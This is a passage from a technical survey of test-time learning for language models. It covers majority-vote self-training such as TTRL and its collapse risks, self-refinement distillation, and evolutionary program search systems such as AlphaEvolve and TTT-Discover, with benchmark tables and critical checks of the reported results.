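One likely explanation is that the models learned to finish their answers and present them properly. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems but 36.3% of those of medium difficulty, the opposite of what we would expect if the scores reflected only mathematical skill. Its answers to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, with a limit of 3,072. After training on those problems, its answers to them averaged 624 tokens and 71.2% were correct.

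The transfer results point the same way. Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on each benchmark and found that it improved on the others as well, which they take as evidence that it had not merely overfitted to its training questions. Liao and colleagues give figures for the 1.5-billion-parameter model:

| TTRL training questions | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7% | 28.6% | 32.7% |
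| AIME 2024 | 15.8% | 42.9% | 65.5% |
| AMC | 11.5% | 48.9% | 66.6% |
| MATH-500 | 10.8% | 43.2% | 73.0% |

Training on the thirty AIME questions alone raised the MATH-500 score by 32.8 points, about four fifths of the gain from training on MATH-500 itself. Training on thirty hard questions can teach a model to stop rambling and put its final answer where the grading program will find it, but is unlikely to teach it the content of a much broader and easier test.

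Qwen's developers also publish an instruction-tuned version of the same model, which has already learned to answer in the expected form. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that this version scored 73.2% on MATH-500 before TTRL and 77.9% after. Its starting score was almost exactly what the base version reached with TTRL. The test settings differed somewhat, but the gain of about 5 points is probably a better guide than the base version's 40 to what TTRL adds to a finished model. Wang and colleagues also tracked the instruction-tuned model question by question on AMC, using their own variant of TTRL. Most of the improvement came from questions that the original majority vote had already solved, and the model only occasionally solved others.

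### When the majority is wrong

Taking more votes protects against bad luck but not against a mistake that the model makes most of the time. Wang and colleagues separate the two kinds of error using questions with only two possible answers. If each attempt is right with probability p, the chance that m votes fail to pick the answer the model favours is at most

exp(−2m(p − ½)²)

which shrinks quickly as m grows. The favoured answer may still be wrong. With p = 60%, a vote over 15 attempts picks the wrong answer about 21% of the time, and a vote over 65 attempts about 5% of the time. With p = 40%, the same votes are wrong 79% and 95% of the time. Extra attempts then make the wrong label more dependable.

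Training adds a feedback loop. When a wrong answer wins the vote, the update makes it more common, so it wins the next vote by a larger margin. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), some of whom helped create TTRL, conclude in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that rewards based on a model's own agreement or confidence all sharpen its existing preferences. Accuracy rose and then fell with every such method they tried. How soon it fell depended mainly on how well the model's initial confidence matched its correctness. Training on a small set of questions was safer and could avoid collapse even when all of the model's initial preferences were wrong.

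Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, looked for this damage in individual problems. They compared the share of correct attempts on each problem at the start of training (averaged over the first three checkpoints) with the share at the end (averaged over the last five), and sorted the problems into six classes. The last two columns give the share of MATH-500 problems in each class after TTRL:

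| Class | Correct at the start | Correct at the end | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable, always right | at least 70% | at least 60% | 2.8% | 63.0% |
| Degraded | at least 50% | over 20 points lower | 53.8% | 13.8% |
| Marginally degraded | 15–70% | over 15 points lower | 6.4% | 2.0% |
| Marginally stable | 15–70% | at most 15 points lower, or higher | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Learned | under 15% | at least 50% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
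| Always wrong | under 15% | under 50% | 36.4% | 20.2% |

Qwen3-4B, a stronger model, got worse on only 0.8% of the problems, and 0.4% counted as learned. It reliably answered about three quarters of the problems before training, so its votes mostly reinforced correct answers.

The definitions may make learning look rarer than it is. A problem that goes from 20% to 90% correct counts as marginally stable, while one that goes from 70% to 49% counts as degraded. A fairer comparison would require the same size of change in both directions.

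The figures for Llama-3.2-3B also conflict with its overall score. Lin and colleagues report that the share of correct attempts on its degraded problems fell by 63 points on average. With the smaller changes in the other classes, that implies an overall drop of about 36 points, yet they report that its pass@1 on MATH-500 rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. For Qwen2.5-7B, the changes by class imply a drop of 9 points, but the reported score rose by 4. The pass@1 figures might come from better checkpoints than the final ones. But Wang and colleagues' own TTRL run of Llama-3.2-3B rose from 40.3% to 57.4% at its final checkpoint. So it is doubtful that TTRL typically causes a sharp drop in this model's accuracy on half of the problems.

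Wang and colleagues' other runs show more clearly that TTRL can do serious damage. The researchers fixed the amount of training in advance and scored the last checkpoint, since a user without an answer key can't tell when accuracy starts to fall. Three of 30 TTRL runs collapsed altogether. In another run, on 1,351 mathematics questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B fell from 39.5% to 10.9%. The larger Qwen2.5-7B improved from 72.4% to 76.1% on the same questions.

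### Checking the votes

*Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that majority voting reduces dozens of attempts to a single answer and discards the rest, including any correct answers in the minority. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) describes a more cautious rule, which accepts a majority answer as correct only when agreement is strong and also labels some answers as wrong.

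Lin and colleagues tracked how often the winning answer changed. On problems that Llama-3.2-3B ended up getting wrong or doing much worse on, the correct answer won about 58% of the votes early in training, but almost none by the final third. The winner changed often at first and then settled, usually before overall accuracy fell. Their method, TTRL-Guard, therefore reduces rewards while the winner keeps changing, and gives a small reward to any minority answer with at least a quarter of the attempts. It also skips most updates on questions where the vote has settled again after a period in which answers competed. This raised Llama-3.2-3B's pass@1 on MATH-500 from 52.1% with TTRL to 57.3%. The share of problems classed as learned rose only from 0.2% to 0.8%, so the method seems to work mainly by preventing losses.

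Remedies that use outside information can do more. Liao and colleagues had a second small model turn each attempt's calculations into a Python program and run it. An attempt gets five votes instead of one if the program's output matches its final answer. Suppose twenty attempts agree on a wrong answer and ten on the right one. If the check passes one of the twenty and five of the ten, the wrong answer gets 24 votes and the right one gets 30. Training then proceeds as in TTRL, with the answer that wins this weighted vote as the label.

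This method, T³RL, beat TTRL in all fifteen combinations of model and mathematics benchmark. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved most on AIME 2024, scoring 20.8% with T³RL and 15.8% with TTRL. On MATH-500 its score rose only from 73.0% to 74.6%, less than the variation between repeated runs. The check was right about three quarters of the time, which is why giving extra votes to attempts that passed worked better than discarding every attempt that failed. When Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B checked its own attempts, it reached only 16.7% on AIME, so most of its 5-point gain depended on the separate coding model. Two other models kept nearly all of their gains when they checked their own attempts.

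The results were more striking on logic puzzles in which knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. The second model translated each proposed solution into formal constraints, and Z3, a program that solves such constraints, tested them. A small Qwen model started at 52.1% accuracy on puzzles held out for testing. TTRL lowered its accuracy to 48.6%, while T³RL raised it to 78.5%. Both methods used the same learning algorithm, but T³RL did better because its selector could identify a correct answer even when it was not the most common one.

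### Solving a question again with the last attempt in view

Many questions have no such checker. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Consistency*, tried to get a better signal from the model alone by letting each attempt build on the one before. Their method, test-time recursive self-improvement (TT-RSI), combines a way of answering with a way of training.

To answer a question, the model first writes an ordinary solution. It then gets the question again with the full text of that solution, labelled only as a previous attempt with no indication of whether it is right, and instructions to solve the problem independently. Each new solution replaces the old one in the next prompt. After ten refinements, the system returns the eleventh solution. Each refinement prompt includes only the visible solution, not the long private reasoning that these models write first.

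Each refinement can correct a wrong answer or spoil a right one. Wu and colleagues call the chance of correcting a wrong answer the fix rate, f, and the chance of spoiling a right one the break rate, b. If a share a of the answers is right, then after one more refinement the share is

a(1 − b) + (1 − a)f

The new accuracy equals a when refinement fixes as many answers as it breaks, which happens at a = f/(f + b). Wu and colleagues call this the balance point. If both rates stay constant, repeated refinement moves accuracy towards this point from either side, so a model that starts above it becomes less accurate.

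For Qwen3-4B on two competitions, 53.8% of first attempts were right, the fix rate was 3.84% and the break rate was 1.96%. Out of 1,000 first attempts, a refinement would fix about 18 of the 462 wrong ones and break about 11 of the 538 right ones, a net gain of seven. Wu and colleagues compared this prompt with three alternatives:

| What the model sees | Accuracy after ten refinements | Fix rate | Break rate | Balance point |
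|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full previous solution, described neutrally | 63.6% | 3.84% | 1.96% | 65.4% |
| Only the previous final answer | 59.3% | 7.01% | 3.95% | 60.6% |
| Full solution, with instructions to check and correct it | 60.4% | 2.12% | 1.24% | 60.0% |
| A solution to a different question | 50.6% | 14.43% | 13.80% | 49.6% |

The unrelated solution led to the highest rate of corrections, but it caused new mistakes at nearly as high a rate and left the model worse off than its first attempt. Telling the model to look for errors also did worse than leaving the choice to it.

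The constant rates are only a rough approximation. Starting from 53.8%, they predict about 59% after ten neutral refinements, below the 63.6% that Wu and colleagues observed. The fix rate was probably higher in the early steps, when some easier questions were still wrong.

### Putting the refinements into the weights

The gains from refinement end with the session, so Wu and colleagues also train the model to retain them. They use self-distillation, in which the model (the student) learns to match the predictions of a copy (the teacher) that sees helpful extra text the student doesn't. The teacher keeps the original weights throughout. The student writes a short solution, and a loss measures how far its predictions are from the teacher's at each token.

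Each update needs only a first solution and one refinement of it, both written by the current version of the model. Three losses, added with equal weight, use them as follows:

| Loss | What the student sees | What the teacher sees |
|---|---|---|
| Answering | the question | the question and the first solution |
| Refining | the question and the first solution | the question and the refined solution |
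| Shortcut | the question | the question and the refined solution |

The answering loss trains the model to produce on its first attempt what it would otherwise produce on its second. The refining loss trains it to make a better refinement from the same starting point. The shortcut loss, which Wu and colleagues call accelerated distillation, uses the refined solution to improve the first attempt directly. It puts more weight on tokens where the teacher's prediction changes when the refined solution replaces the first one.

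No loss depends on whether a solution is correct, and nothing outside the model supplies that information, so the method works only if refinements fix more answers than they break. Wu and colleagues prove that, with idealised updates and constant rates, training improves the first attempt under exactly the same condition as refinement does. They also show that after n perfect updates without the shortcut loss, the model's first attempt is equivalent to attempt n + 1 of the original chain. In this idealised account, training ends up at the original chain's balance point.

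Wu and colleagues tested three Qwen3 models on five recent sets of competition problems: AIME 2025 and 2026, the Harvard–MIT tournament (HMMT) of February 2025 and 2026, and Brown University's BRUMO 2025. They trained each model on each set separately, without the answers, for 100 updates. TTPO, the strongest rival on average, trains on solutions that agree with the majority vote and penalises those that don't. Average accuracies over the five sets were:

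| Method | Attempts when answering | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1 | 34.8% | 55.8% | 60.1% |
| TTRL | 1 | 36.2% | 58.0% | 61.3% |
| TTPO | 1 | 40.0% | 59.6% | 61.8% |
| TT-RSI training | 1 | 42.0% | 61.9% | 64.2% |
| Original model with refinement | 11 | 39.7% | 64.3% | 66.3% |
| TTPO with a majority vote | as many tokens as TT-RSI | 44.7% | 65.8% | 67.6% |
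| Full TT-RSI | 11 | 50.5% | 69.6% | 72.2% |

The full method scored 13.9 points higher on average than the original models, but it uses eleven attempts at every question. With one attempt, the trained models gained 5.8 points, and only this gain counts as lasting learning. This gain shrank with model size, from 7.1 points for the smallest model to 4.1 for the largest.

TTRL raised scores by only 1 to 2 points here, far less than in its original experiments. The Qwen3 models had already been trained extensively in reasoning and could write up to 38,912 tokens, so they had less to gain from learning to finish and format their answers.

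Wu and colleagues also checked whether their training could overturn a wrong majority. In 64 attempts at each of the thirty AIME 2026 questions, the original Qwen3-4B's most common answer was wrong on six. On those six, TT-RSI training raised the share of correct attempts from 5.7% to 12.8%, and the majority became correct on two. TTRL lowered the share slightly and changed none of the six majorities. But the TT-RSI model's majority vote was still right on 80% of all thirty questions, so it must have lost two that the original model's vote had got right.

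### Transfer to other contests

These results still come from questions that the models had practised on. For a test on new ones, Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on one contest and then tested it on three others without further updates. They included OPSD-TTT, a simpler form of self-distillation in which the teacher sees the model's own final answer but no refined solution. All scores are for single attempts:

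| Trained on | Tested on | Original | TTRL | OPSD-TTT | TT-RSI training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | HMMT 2025 | 40.3% | 40.8% | 43.3% | 43.6% |
| | HMMT 2026 | 42.7% | 40.2% | 42.9% | 43.7% |
| | BRUMO 2025 | 62.8% | 62.2% | 65.3% | 65.6% |
| | Average | 48.6% | 47.7% | 50.5% | 51.0% |
| HMMT 2026 | AIME 2025 | 68.1% | 68.3% | 69.2% | 69.4% |
| | AIME 2026 | 65.0% | 63.1% | 68.1% | 68.3% |
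| | BRUMO 2025 | 62.8% | 63.6% | 65.8% | 67.2% |
| | Average | 65.3% | 65.0% | 67.7% | 68.3% |

TT-RSI raised the score on every contest, by an average of 2.4 points when the model trained on AIME 2026 and 3.1 points when it trained on HMMT 2026. This is evidence of lasting learning, because the trained model had only one attempt at each question and had not trained on any of them.

The average gain of 2.4 points is small, though, equal to about two more correct answers across about ninety questions. Wu and colleagues drew twelve answers per question, few enough that random variation could move the difference between two averages by a point or more, and they list only one random seed for training. The consistent direction of the change across contests makes pure luck less likely, although BRUMO 2025 appears in both halves of the test.

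In two comparisons, only between a quarter and a half of the improvement on practised questions carried over to new ones. Training on AIME 2026 itself raised the score on that contest by 7.5 points, while training on HMMT 2026 raised it by 3.3. The HMMT 2026 score rose by 4.0 points after training on that contest and by 1.0 after training on AIME 2026.

The test also provides little evidence that the refinements caused the transfer. Without them, OPSD-TTT scored 0.4 points lower in one run and 0.6 in the other, differences that chance could easily explain. TTRL's averages fell by 0.9 and 0.3 points, too little to show harm, but it showed no sign of the large transfer that Zuo and colleagues found when they started from base models.

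All four contests in each run are mathematics competitions with short final answers. By the degrees of transfer described earlier, the new questions are unseen variants from the same family. They can't show whether practising on AIME would make a model better or worse at physics or programming. The models all came from one family and had at most 8 billion parameters.

The experiment also doesn't test whether learning accumulates. The 100 updates repeatedly used the same small set of questions, and the AIME and HMMT runs started from separate copies of the original model. To test accumulation, researchers would need to train one copy on one contest, then on the other, and then retest it on the first.

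## Many attempts at one problem in AlphaEvolve and TTT-Discover

TTRL and its relatives train on a set of questions, and researchers judge them by average accuracy. The average hardly matters to a mathematician who wants a better bound or an engineer who wants a faster program, because they need only one very good solution. AlphaEvolve and TTT-Discover both make thousands of attempts at one such problem and save earlier attempts to build on. TTT-Discover also trains its model on the problem as it goes, while AlphaEvolve keeps its models frozen.

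The winning solution can stay in use for years whether or not the model gets better at solving other problems.

### How AlphaEvolve works

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that Google DeepMind built to improve computer programs. The user supplies a starting program, which can be crude, and marks the parts that may change. The user also writes an evaluation function that runs a candidate program and returns a score. In mathematics, the program usually searches for an object, such as an arrangement of circles in a square, and the score measures how good it is.

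The system then repeats a loop. It draws a parent program from a database, along with a few other earlier programs for inspiration, and puts their code and scores into a prompt. A language model proposes changes to the parent. The system applies the changes, runs the new program, and adds it to the database with its score. Most proposals come from a fast model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, with occasional ones from a slower and stronger model, Gemini 2.0 Pro. The system runs easy tests on each new program first, so it wastes little time on broken ones.

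*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), a later paper on the same system, compares the loop to natural selection, with the model supplying mutations and the evaluator measuring fitness. Besides the top scorers, AlphaEvolve's database keeps programs that differ from them, because the top scorers may all be versions of one idea and a different program could lead to a better one.

Saving partial progress is a large advantage over best-of-n, where every attempt starts from the same place. One of AlphaEvolve's programs took 15 successive changes to develop. Suppose each change has a 1% chance of turning up in an attempt. A single attempt would then have a 1 in 10^30 chance of making all 15. If the system recognises and saves each improvement, it needs about 100 attempts per change, or 1,500 in total. Real changes are not this independent, but Novikov and colleagues found that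 AlphaEvolve did much worse on two problems when every prompt contained the original program instead of an improved version.

The program with 15 changes, which searches for ways to multiply matrices, found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. For the previous 56 years, the best known method had needed 49. Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on over 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known construction on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%.

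### Solutions that Google kept

Some of AlphaEvolve's programs went into permanent use at Google. One is a formula a few lines long that helps decide which machine in a data centre should run a waiting job. It compares the processor time and memory the job needs with what each machine has free. Novikov and colleagues tested it on recent workloads that the search had not used, and Google then installed it in all its data centres. It recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources, which would otherwise sit idle. Google preferred it to a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, partly because engineers can read and debug a short formula.

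Another program sped up the training of Gemini itself. Large matrix multiplications run faster when the software cuts them into blocks of the right size, and the best size depends on the shapes of the matrices. AlphaEvolve used half of a collection of real matrix shapes to develop a rule for choosing the size. Across all the kernels (the small programs that do these calculations on the chip), the rule gave an average speed-up of 23% over the one experts had designed. This cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.

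That is a lasting gain, but it doesn't make Gemini better at designing algorithms. It lets Google train the same model in slightly less time, or a slightly better one in the same time. Novikov and colleagues call the gains moderate and say the feedback loop takes months. They suggest training the next base models to reproduce what AlphaEvolve achieves with the current ones, but they had not yet done so.

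AlphaEvolve also simplified a circuit for one of Google's chips by removing unnecessary bits, though other design software later found the same simplification. AlphaEvolve made one version of an attention kernel, the code for a central calculation in language models, 32% faster.

A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) listed more uses. In Google's Spanner database, a new rule for reorganising stored data cut extra disk writes by 20%. The payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest models. AlphaEvolve also improved a program that corrects DNA sequencing errors, reducing mistakes in detecting genetic variants by 30%. According to Tamulevičius, a Google engineer, the system is now generally available on Google Cloud.

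These solutions transfer to new inputs. The scheduling formula works on jobs that did not exist when AlphaEvolve found it. But what was learned is all in the formula. The models that proposed it were frozen, so they would have to start from scratch on a different scheduling problem, except for anything a person put in the prompt.

### Training for the best attempt

*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) compares a frozen model in such a search to a student who keeps guessing at an assignment and never absorbs the ideas behind it. Its method, TTT-Discover, runs reinforcement learning on the single problem the user wants to solve.

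Ordinary reinforcement learning raises the average reward, which suits a model that many people will use. It can also favour safe attempts that score fairly well over risky ones that might set a record. TTT-Discover instead maximises

log( average of exp(β · R) )

where R is an attempt's reward and the average is over attempts that begin from the same earlier solution. The larger β is, the more the result depends on the best attempts. In training, each attempt gets an advantage of exp(β · R) divided by the group's average of exp(β · R), minus 1. A further penalty discourages drift from the original model.

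Suppose four attempts score 0, 8, 9 and 10. The table shows how strongly each kind of training would encourage or discourage them, leaving out the drift penalty:

| Score | Advantage when training for the average | Advantage in TTT-Discover with β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6.75 | −1.00 |
| 8 | +1.25 | −0.64 |
| 9 | +2.25 | −0.02 |
| 10 | +3.25 | +1.66 |

Training for the average makes all three decent attempts more likely, while TTT-Discover does this only for the best one. The weights it gives attempts have the same form as those in soft best-of-n, with β in place of 1/T, but they are used to change the model rather than just to choose an answer.

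No fixed β works well throughout a run. Near a record, good solutions differ by very little. If the reward is 1 divided by a bound, improving the bound from 0.380906 to 0.380876 raises the reward by 0.0002. With β = 2, the better attempt would get a weight only 0.04% larger. A much larger β would fix this but make training unstable early on. TTT-Discover sets β separately for each starting solution, based on a limit on how far the reweighted attempts can move from the model's current distribution.

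### Choosing which solution to build on

Like AlphaEvolve, TTT-Discover saves its earlier solutions and starts new attempts from them. It picks the starting solutions with the highest values of

Q + c · P · √(1 + T) / (1 + n)

This is a version of PUCT, a rule from game-playing programs. Q is the best reward that any attempt starting from the solution has reached, or the solution's own reward if no attempt has started from it yet. P is larger for solutions that rank higher in the archive. T is the total number of times the system has built on any solution, n is the number of times it has built on this one or its descendants, and c sets how much the system explores.

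Game-playing programs usually set Q to the average result. If four attempts from one solution scored 2, 2, 2 and 9, and four from another scored 5 each, the average favours the second solution. The maximum favours the first, which is the better choice for someone who needs only one excellent result. The other term keeps the search from repeatedly building on the same solutions. It is a tenth as large for a solution that the system has built on nine times as for an untried one of the same rank.

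Each TTT-Discover run had 50 training steps. At each step, the model made 512 attempts, in eight groups of 64 that each shared a starting solution. Yuksekgonul and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and trained a small set of additional weights (a LoRA adapter) instead of the whole model. They estimate that a run costs about $500, or roughly two cents per attempt.

### Comparison with 25,600 independent attempts

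A run makes 25,600 attempts, so Yuksekgonul and colleagues also drew 25,600 independent attempts from the untrained model and kept the best. One of the test problems was Erdős's minimum overlap problem, from 1955. The problem is to split the numbers from 1 to 2n into two sets of equal size, A and B, so that the most common difference a − b, with a from A and b from B, occurs as few times as possible. With the numbers 1 to 4, the sets {1, 2} and {3, 4} give the difference −2 twice, while {1, 4} and {2, 3} give four different differences, once each. As n grows, the lowest achievable count for the most common difference, divided by n, approaches a constant whose exact value is unknown. A suitable step function proves an upper bound on that constant, and smaller bounds are better.

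The other problems included two inequalities from analysis and TriMul, a GPU kernel used in protein-structure prediction. Yuksekgonul and colleagues also tried two past AtCoder programming contests and a method for removing noise from measurements of gene activity in single cells. The records are those at the time of the paper, in January 2026:

| Problem | Best human | Best earlier AI | Best of 25,600 | TTT-Discover |
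|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős minimum overlap (lower is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower) | 1.50973 | 1.50314 | 1.51004 | 1.50287 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher) | 0.9015 | 0.9610 | 0.9344 | 0.9591 |
| TriMul on an H100 chip, microseconds (lower) | 1,371 | – | 5,390 | 1,161 |
| TriMul on an A100 chip, microseconds (lower) | 4,531 | – | 9,220 | 2,198 |
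| AtCoder contest 39 (higher) | 566,997 | 558,026 | 554,171 | 567,062 |
| AtCoder contest 58 (higher) | 847,674,723 | 848,373,282 | 772,429,752 | 848,414,228 |
| Single-cell denoising, blood cells (higher) | 0.64 | – | 0.62 | 0.71 |

TTT-Discover beat independent sampling on every problem in the table, but by widely varying margins. On the H100, its kernel was more than four times as fast as the best of 25,600 independent samples and 15% faster than the best human entry. On the Erdős problem, TTT-Discover improved on AlphaEvolve's upper bound of 0.380924 by 0.000048, while independent sampling alone improved on it by 0.000018. The known lower bound is 0.379005, so TTT-Discover closed about 2.5% of the remaining gap.

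TTT-Discover did not beat a later version of AlphaEvolve on the second autocorrelation inequality, and it only matched the best known results on two circle-packing problems. It also failed to beat the best human kernel for MLA-Decode, a calculation in DeepSeek's models. On one AMD chip, its kernel took 1,669 microseconds and the human kernel took 1,654, a difference within the measurement error. TTT-Discover had timed its kernels on a different chip during the search because the AMD chip was hard to rent.

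Two of the winning results also started from strong existing work. On AtCoder contest 39, TTT-Discover started from another AI system's program that would have placed fifth. On the denoising task, it started from MAGIC, the leading existing method. OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, scored 0.70 on denoising with the same model, kept frozen, and the same number of attempts, even though its long prompts cut off many of those attempts. Training the weights therefore made little difference on that task.

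### How much came from changing the weights

Best-of-25,600 differs from TTT-Discover in two ways, since it neither trains the model nor builds on earlier solutions. To separate the two, Yuksekgonul and colleagues reran the H100 kernel problem with parts of the method removed. They timed these kernels with their own software, so the numbers differ slightly from the official ones:

| Training | Where attempts start | Best kernel, microseconds |
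|---|---|---|
| None (best of 25,600) | From scratch | 5,352 |
| For the average reward | From scratch | 5,329 |
| For the best attempts | From scratch | 5,274 |
| None | Earlier solutions | 2,061 |
| For the average reward | Earlier solutions | 1,986 |
| For the best attempts, fixed β | Earlier solutions | 1,484 |
| For the best attempts, adaptive β | Earlier solutions | 1,203 |

Building on earlier solutions, without any training, cut the kernel's running time from 5,352 to 2,061 microseconds, about 79% of the total reduction. Training without saved solutions barely reduced it, probably because the model could not reach a fast kernel in one step however often it practised.

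The model still needed training to beat the best human time of 1,371 microseconds. The frozen model with saved solutions produced a much slower kernel, and training for the average barely improved on that. Only training for the best attempts, with an adaptive β, beat the human time. A simpler rule for picking starting solutions reached 1,329 microseconds with the same training, so the exact form of PUCT mattered less. These results cover one problem, and a lucky early kernel can affect a whole run.

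The method also needs a score that can improve gradually. If a proof checker only accepts or rejects a proof, there is no partial progress to save or reinforce. Yuksekgonul and colleagues call such problems the most important direction for future work. AlphaProof, an earlier Google DeepMind system for formal mathematics, handles them by generating easier variants of the target problem and training on those first.

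### The solution and the skill

A TTT-Discover run produces both a program or mathematical object and a trained adapter. Anyone can use the program, such as a GPU kernel, without the model that wrote it. The search timed candidate kernels only on the H100, but the resulting kernel also beat the best human entries on three other chips.

The adapter may be worth much less. Yuksekgonul and colleagues assume that nobody will deploy the trained model afterwards, so it can do badly on average as long as it reaches one new record. By the end of a run, it has trained 50 times on variations of a single problem. The objective doesn't reward it for writing other kernels well or keeping its other abilities. Removing the adapter restores the original gpt-oss-120b and discards anything learned during the run.

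This choice is deliberate, since a laboratory that needs one kernel has no reason to pay for a model that generalises. The records in the table are therefore evidence of lasting solutions, but they provide little evidence about lasting skill. Testing for skill would require freezing the trained weights and starting a new search with them.

### Testing the trained weights on other problems

*ThetaEvolve* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025) ran that test. It is one of several systems from around the same time, along with EvoTune and MiGrATe, that combine a search over saved solutions with training on a single problem. It follows AlphaEvolve's design but uses one small model and a database of up to 10,000 programs, compared with 70 in OpenEvolve. At each step, the model writes 16 new versions of each of 32 parent programs, and GRPO updates the weights according to their scores. A program that duplicates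 an existing one gets a penalty, because otherwise the model could earn a good reward by copying the best program so far.

One task was to pack 26 circles into a square so as to maximize the sum of their radii. After 200 steps with training, the small model ProRL-1.5B-v2 reached a best sum of 2.35, averaged over three runs. Without training, it averaged only 2.10 even after 600 steps. An 8-billion-parameter model reached about 2.636 with or without training, slightly above AlphaEvolve's published record, and training changed only the fifth decimal place. Training therefore helped the weak model far more than the stronger one, which could already find a near-optimal packing by search alone.

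Wang and colleagues then froze the small model's weights from step 150 of its best run and used them to start new searches. On circle packing, the frozen trained model improved faster than the original model and reached a better final score. It also did better on average on problems it had not trained on, often matching or beating models trained directly on those problems. Its best scores on these new problems improved only slightly.

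This is evidence of a lasting skill, because the weights had changed, the new search had the same budget as the one it was compared with, and the gain extended to other problems. Unlike the skills in the earlier sections, this one is the ability to make small improvements to an existing program. It shows up over thousands of attempts and might not be visible in one.

Learning to write edits in the required format doesn't explain the model's gain from training on an autocorrelation problem, where lower scores are better. Wang and colleagues trained another copy with a reward for correct formatting alone, and it averaged 1.678, no better than the untrained model's 1.677. Training on the real scores gave 1.641. Formatting could still account for part of the transfer to new problems, because they did not report testing the format-trained copy on one. The transfer test also used a single checkpoint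 from the best of three runs, and all the tasks involved editing a program to improve a number. The test doesn't show whether the model lost other abilities.

Training that always started from the original program did worse than ThetaEvolve with a frozen model. Similarly, training without saved solutions barely helped in the TTT-Discover experiment.

### Practising on hundreds of problems first

If training on one problem can help with others, training on many should help more. In *Evolution Fine-Tuning*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) criticise methods like TTT-Discover for discarding what the model has learned once the task is solved. They ran OpenEvolve with a large model, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, on 371 optimisation problems and recorded about 157,000 steps, each consisting of an existing solution and a proposed replacement. They then fine-tuned four smaller models on steps from 355 of the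 problems, using only steps that raised the score.

The choice of which search steps to train on was important. After 100 search steps on the Erdős problem, the original Qwen3-8B reached a bound of 0.4036 (lower is better). A version trained only on steps that improved the bound reached 0.3812. A version also trained on steps that changed nothing or made things worse reached only 0.4921, barely better than the starting program's 0.4951.

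Lee and colleagues report an average gain of 10.22% over 22 held-out problems. The gains were uneven across the eleven problems discussed here. The largest model, with 9 billion parameters, nearly quadrupled its score on AtCoder contest 58, but Lee and colleagues leave that problem out of the averages for this group because the original scores were so low. On the other ten, the largest model improved by about 10% on average, while the other three models improved by only 1.6% to 3.4%. Most of the largest model's average gain came from circle packing, where its score rose 65%, and a matrix problem called Hadamard, where it rose 21%. Its average gain on the remaining eight was about 2%. The 4-billion-parameter model did 62% worse on Hadamard after training. Even after the 65% gain, the largest model scored only 1.94 on circle packing, far below the 2.636 that a model of similar size reached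 with a much longer search.

The results on six competitive-programming problems are stronger for some models. The average score rose from 14.5 to 32.0 for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 32.5 to 46.0 for the largest, while Qwen3-8B hardly changed. The practice therefore gave at least some models a skill that works on new problems within a short search. However, the models learned this skill from a much larger teacher's attempts, not from their own search.

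Lee and colleagues also started a reproduction of TTT-Discover from the practised Qwen3-8B. On the Erdős problem, the practised model reached 0.380948, compared with 0.380956 for the original model. TTT-Discover had reached 0.380932 with the original Qwen3-8B, so the difference between the two implementations was larger than the gain from practice. On circle packing, the practised and original models had identical results. Practice seems to help most when the later search is short. With 25,600 attempts and training on the problem itself, the original model did almost as well as the practised one.

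### Carrying the archive forward

The archive is easier to keep than a skill because it is only a collection of files, but a program for packing circles is of little direct use in answering questions or speeding up a kernel. *EvoMem* (Volkov, Khrulkov and colleagues, 2026) therefore stores the ideas behind successful changes instead of the programs alone. After each run, a language model writes short descriptions of what helped and why, and the system keeps about 13 of the roughly 100 ideas it extracts. In a later run on another problem, it adds up to three relevant ideas to each prompt. The model, Gemini 3 Flash, stays frozen throughout.

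One idea from a problem about spreading points apart was to let the points repel each other like charged particles. A later run on circle packing used this idea instead of a fixed grid. For each test, Volkov and colleagues removed all ideas that came from the same benchmark so the system could not look up an old answer, but ideas from closely related problems could remain.

Averaged over nine benchmarks, final scores were 6.4% better with the stored ideas. Runs with stored ideas also needed only about a sixth as many candidates to reach the ordinary run's final score, based on an average speed-up of 5.93. Individual results varied widely. On GPU kernels, the speed-up ranged from 9 down to 0.05, so one run with stored ideas needed twenty times as many candidates as the ordinary run. On a problem about touching spheres in 12 dimensions, the ideas made the search faster but did not improve the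 final result.

Averaging such ratios also exaggerates the benefit. If two equally good methods each win one comparison by a factor of two, the ratios are 2 and 0.5, which average 1.25. That bias is too small to explain 5.93 by itself, but because the runs vary so much, it makes the true figure hard to know.

The new programs rarely used the advice. The model adopted 4.05% of the ideas it was shown, compared with 0.25% for ideas picked at random, according to an automated comparison of programs with their parents. About 9% of new programs adopted at least one idea. A few adopted ideas could still change a whole run, since later programs inherit them, but luck in the early steps could have a similar effect.

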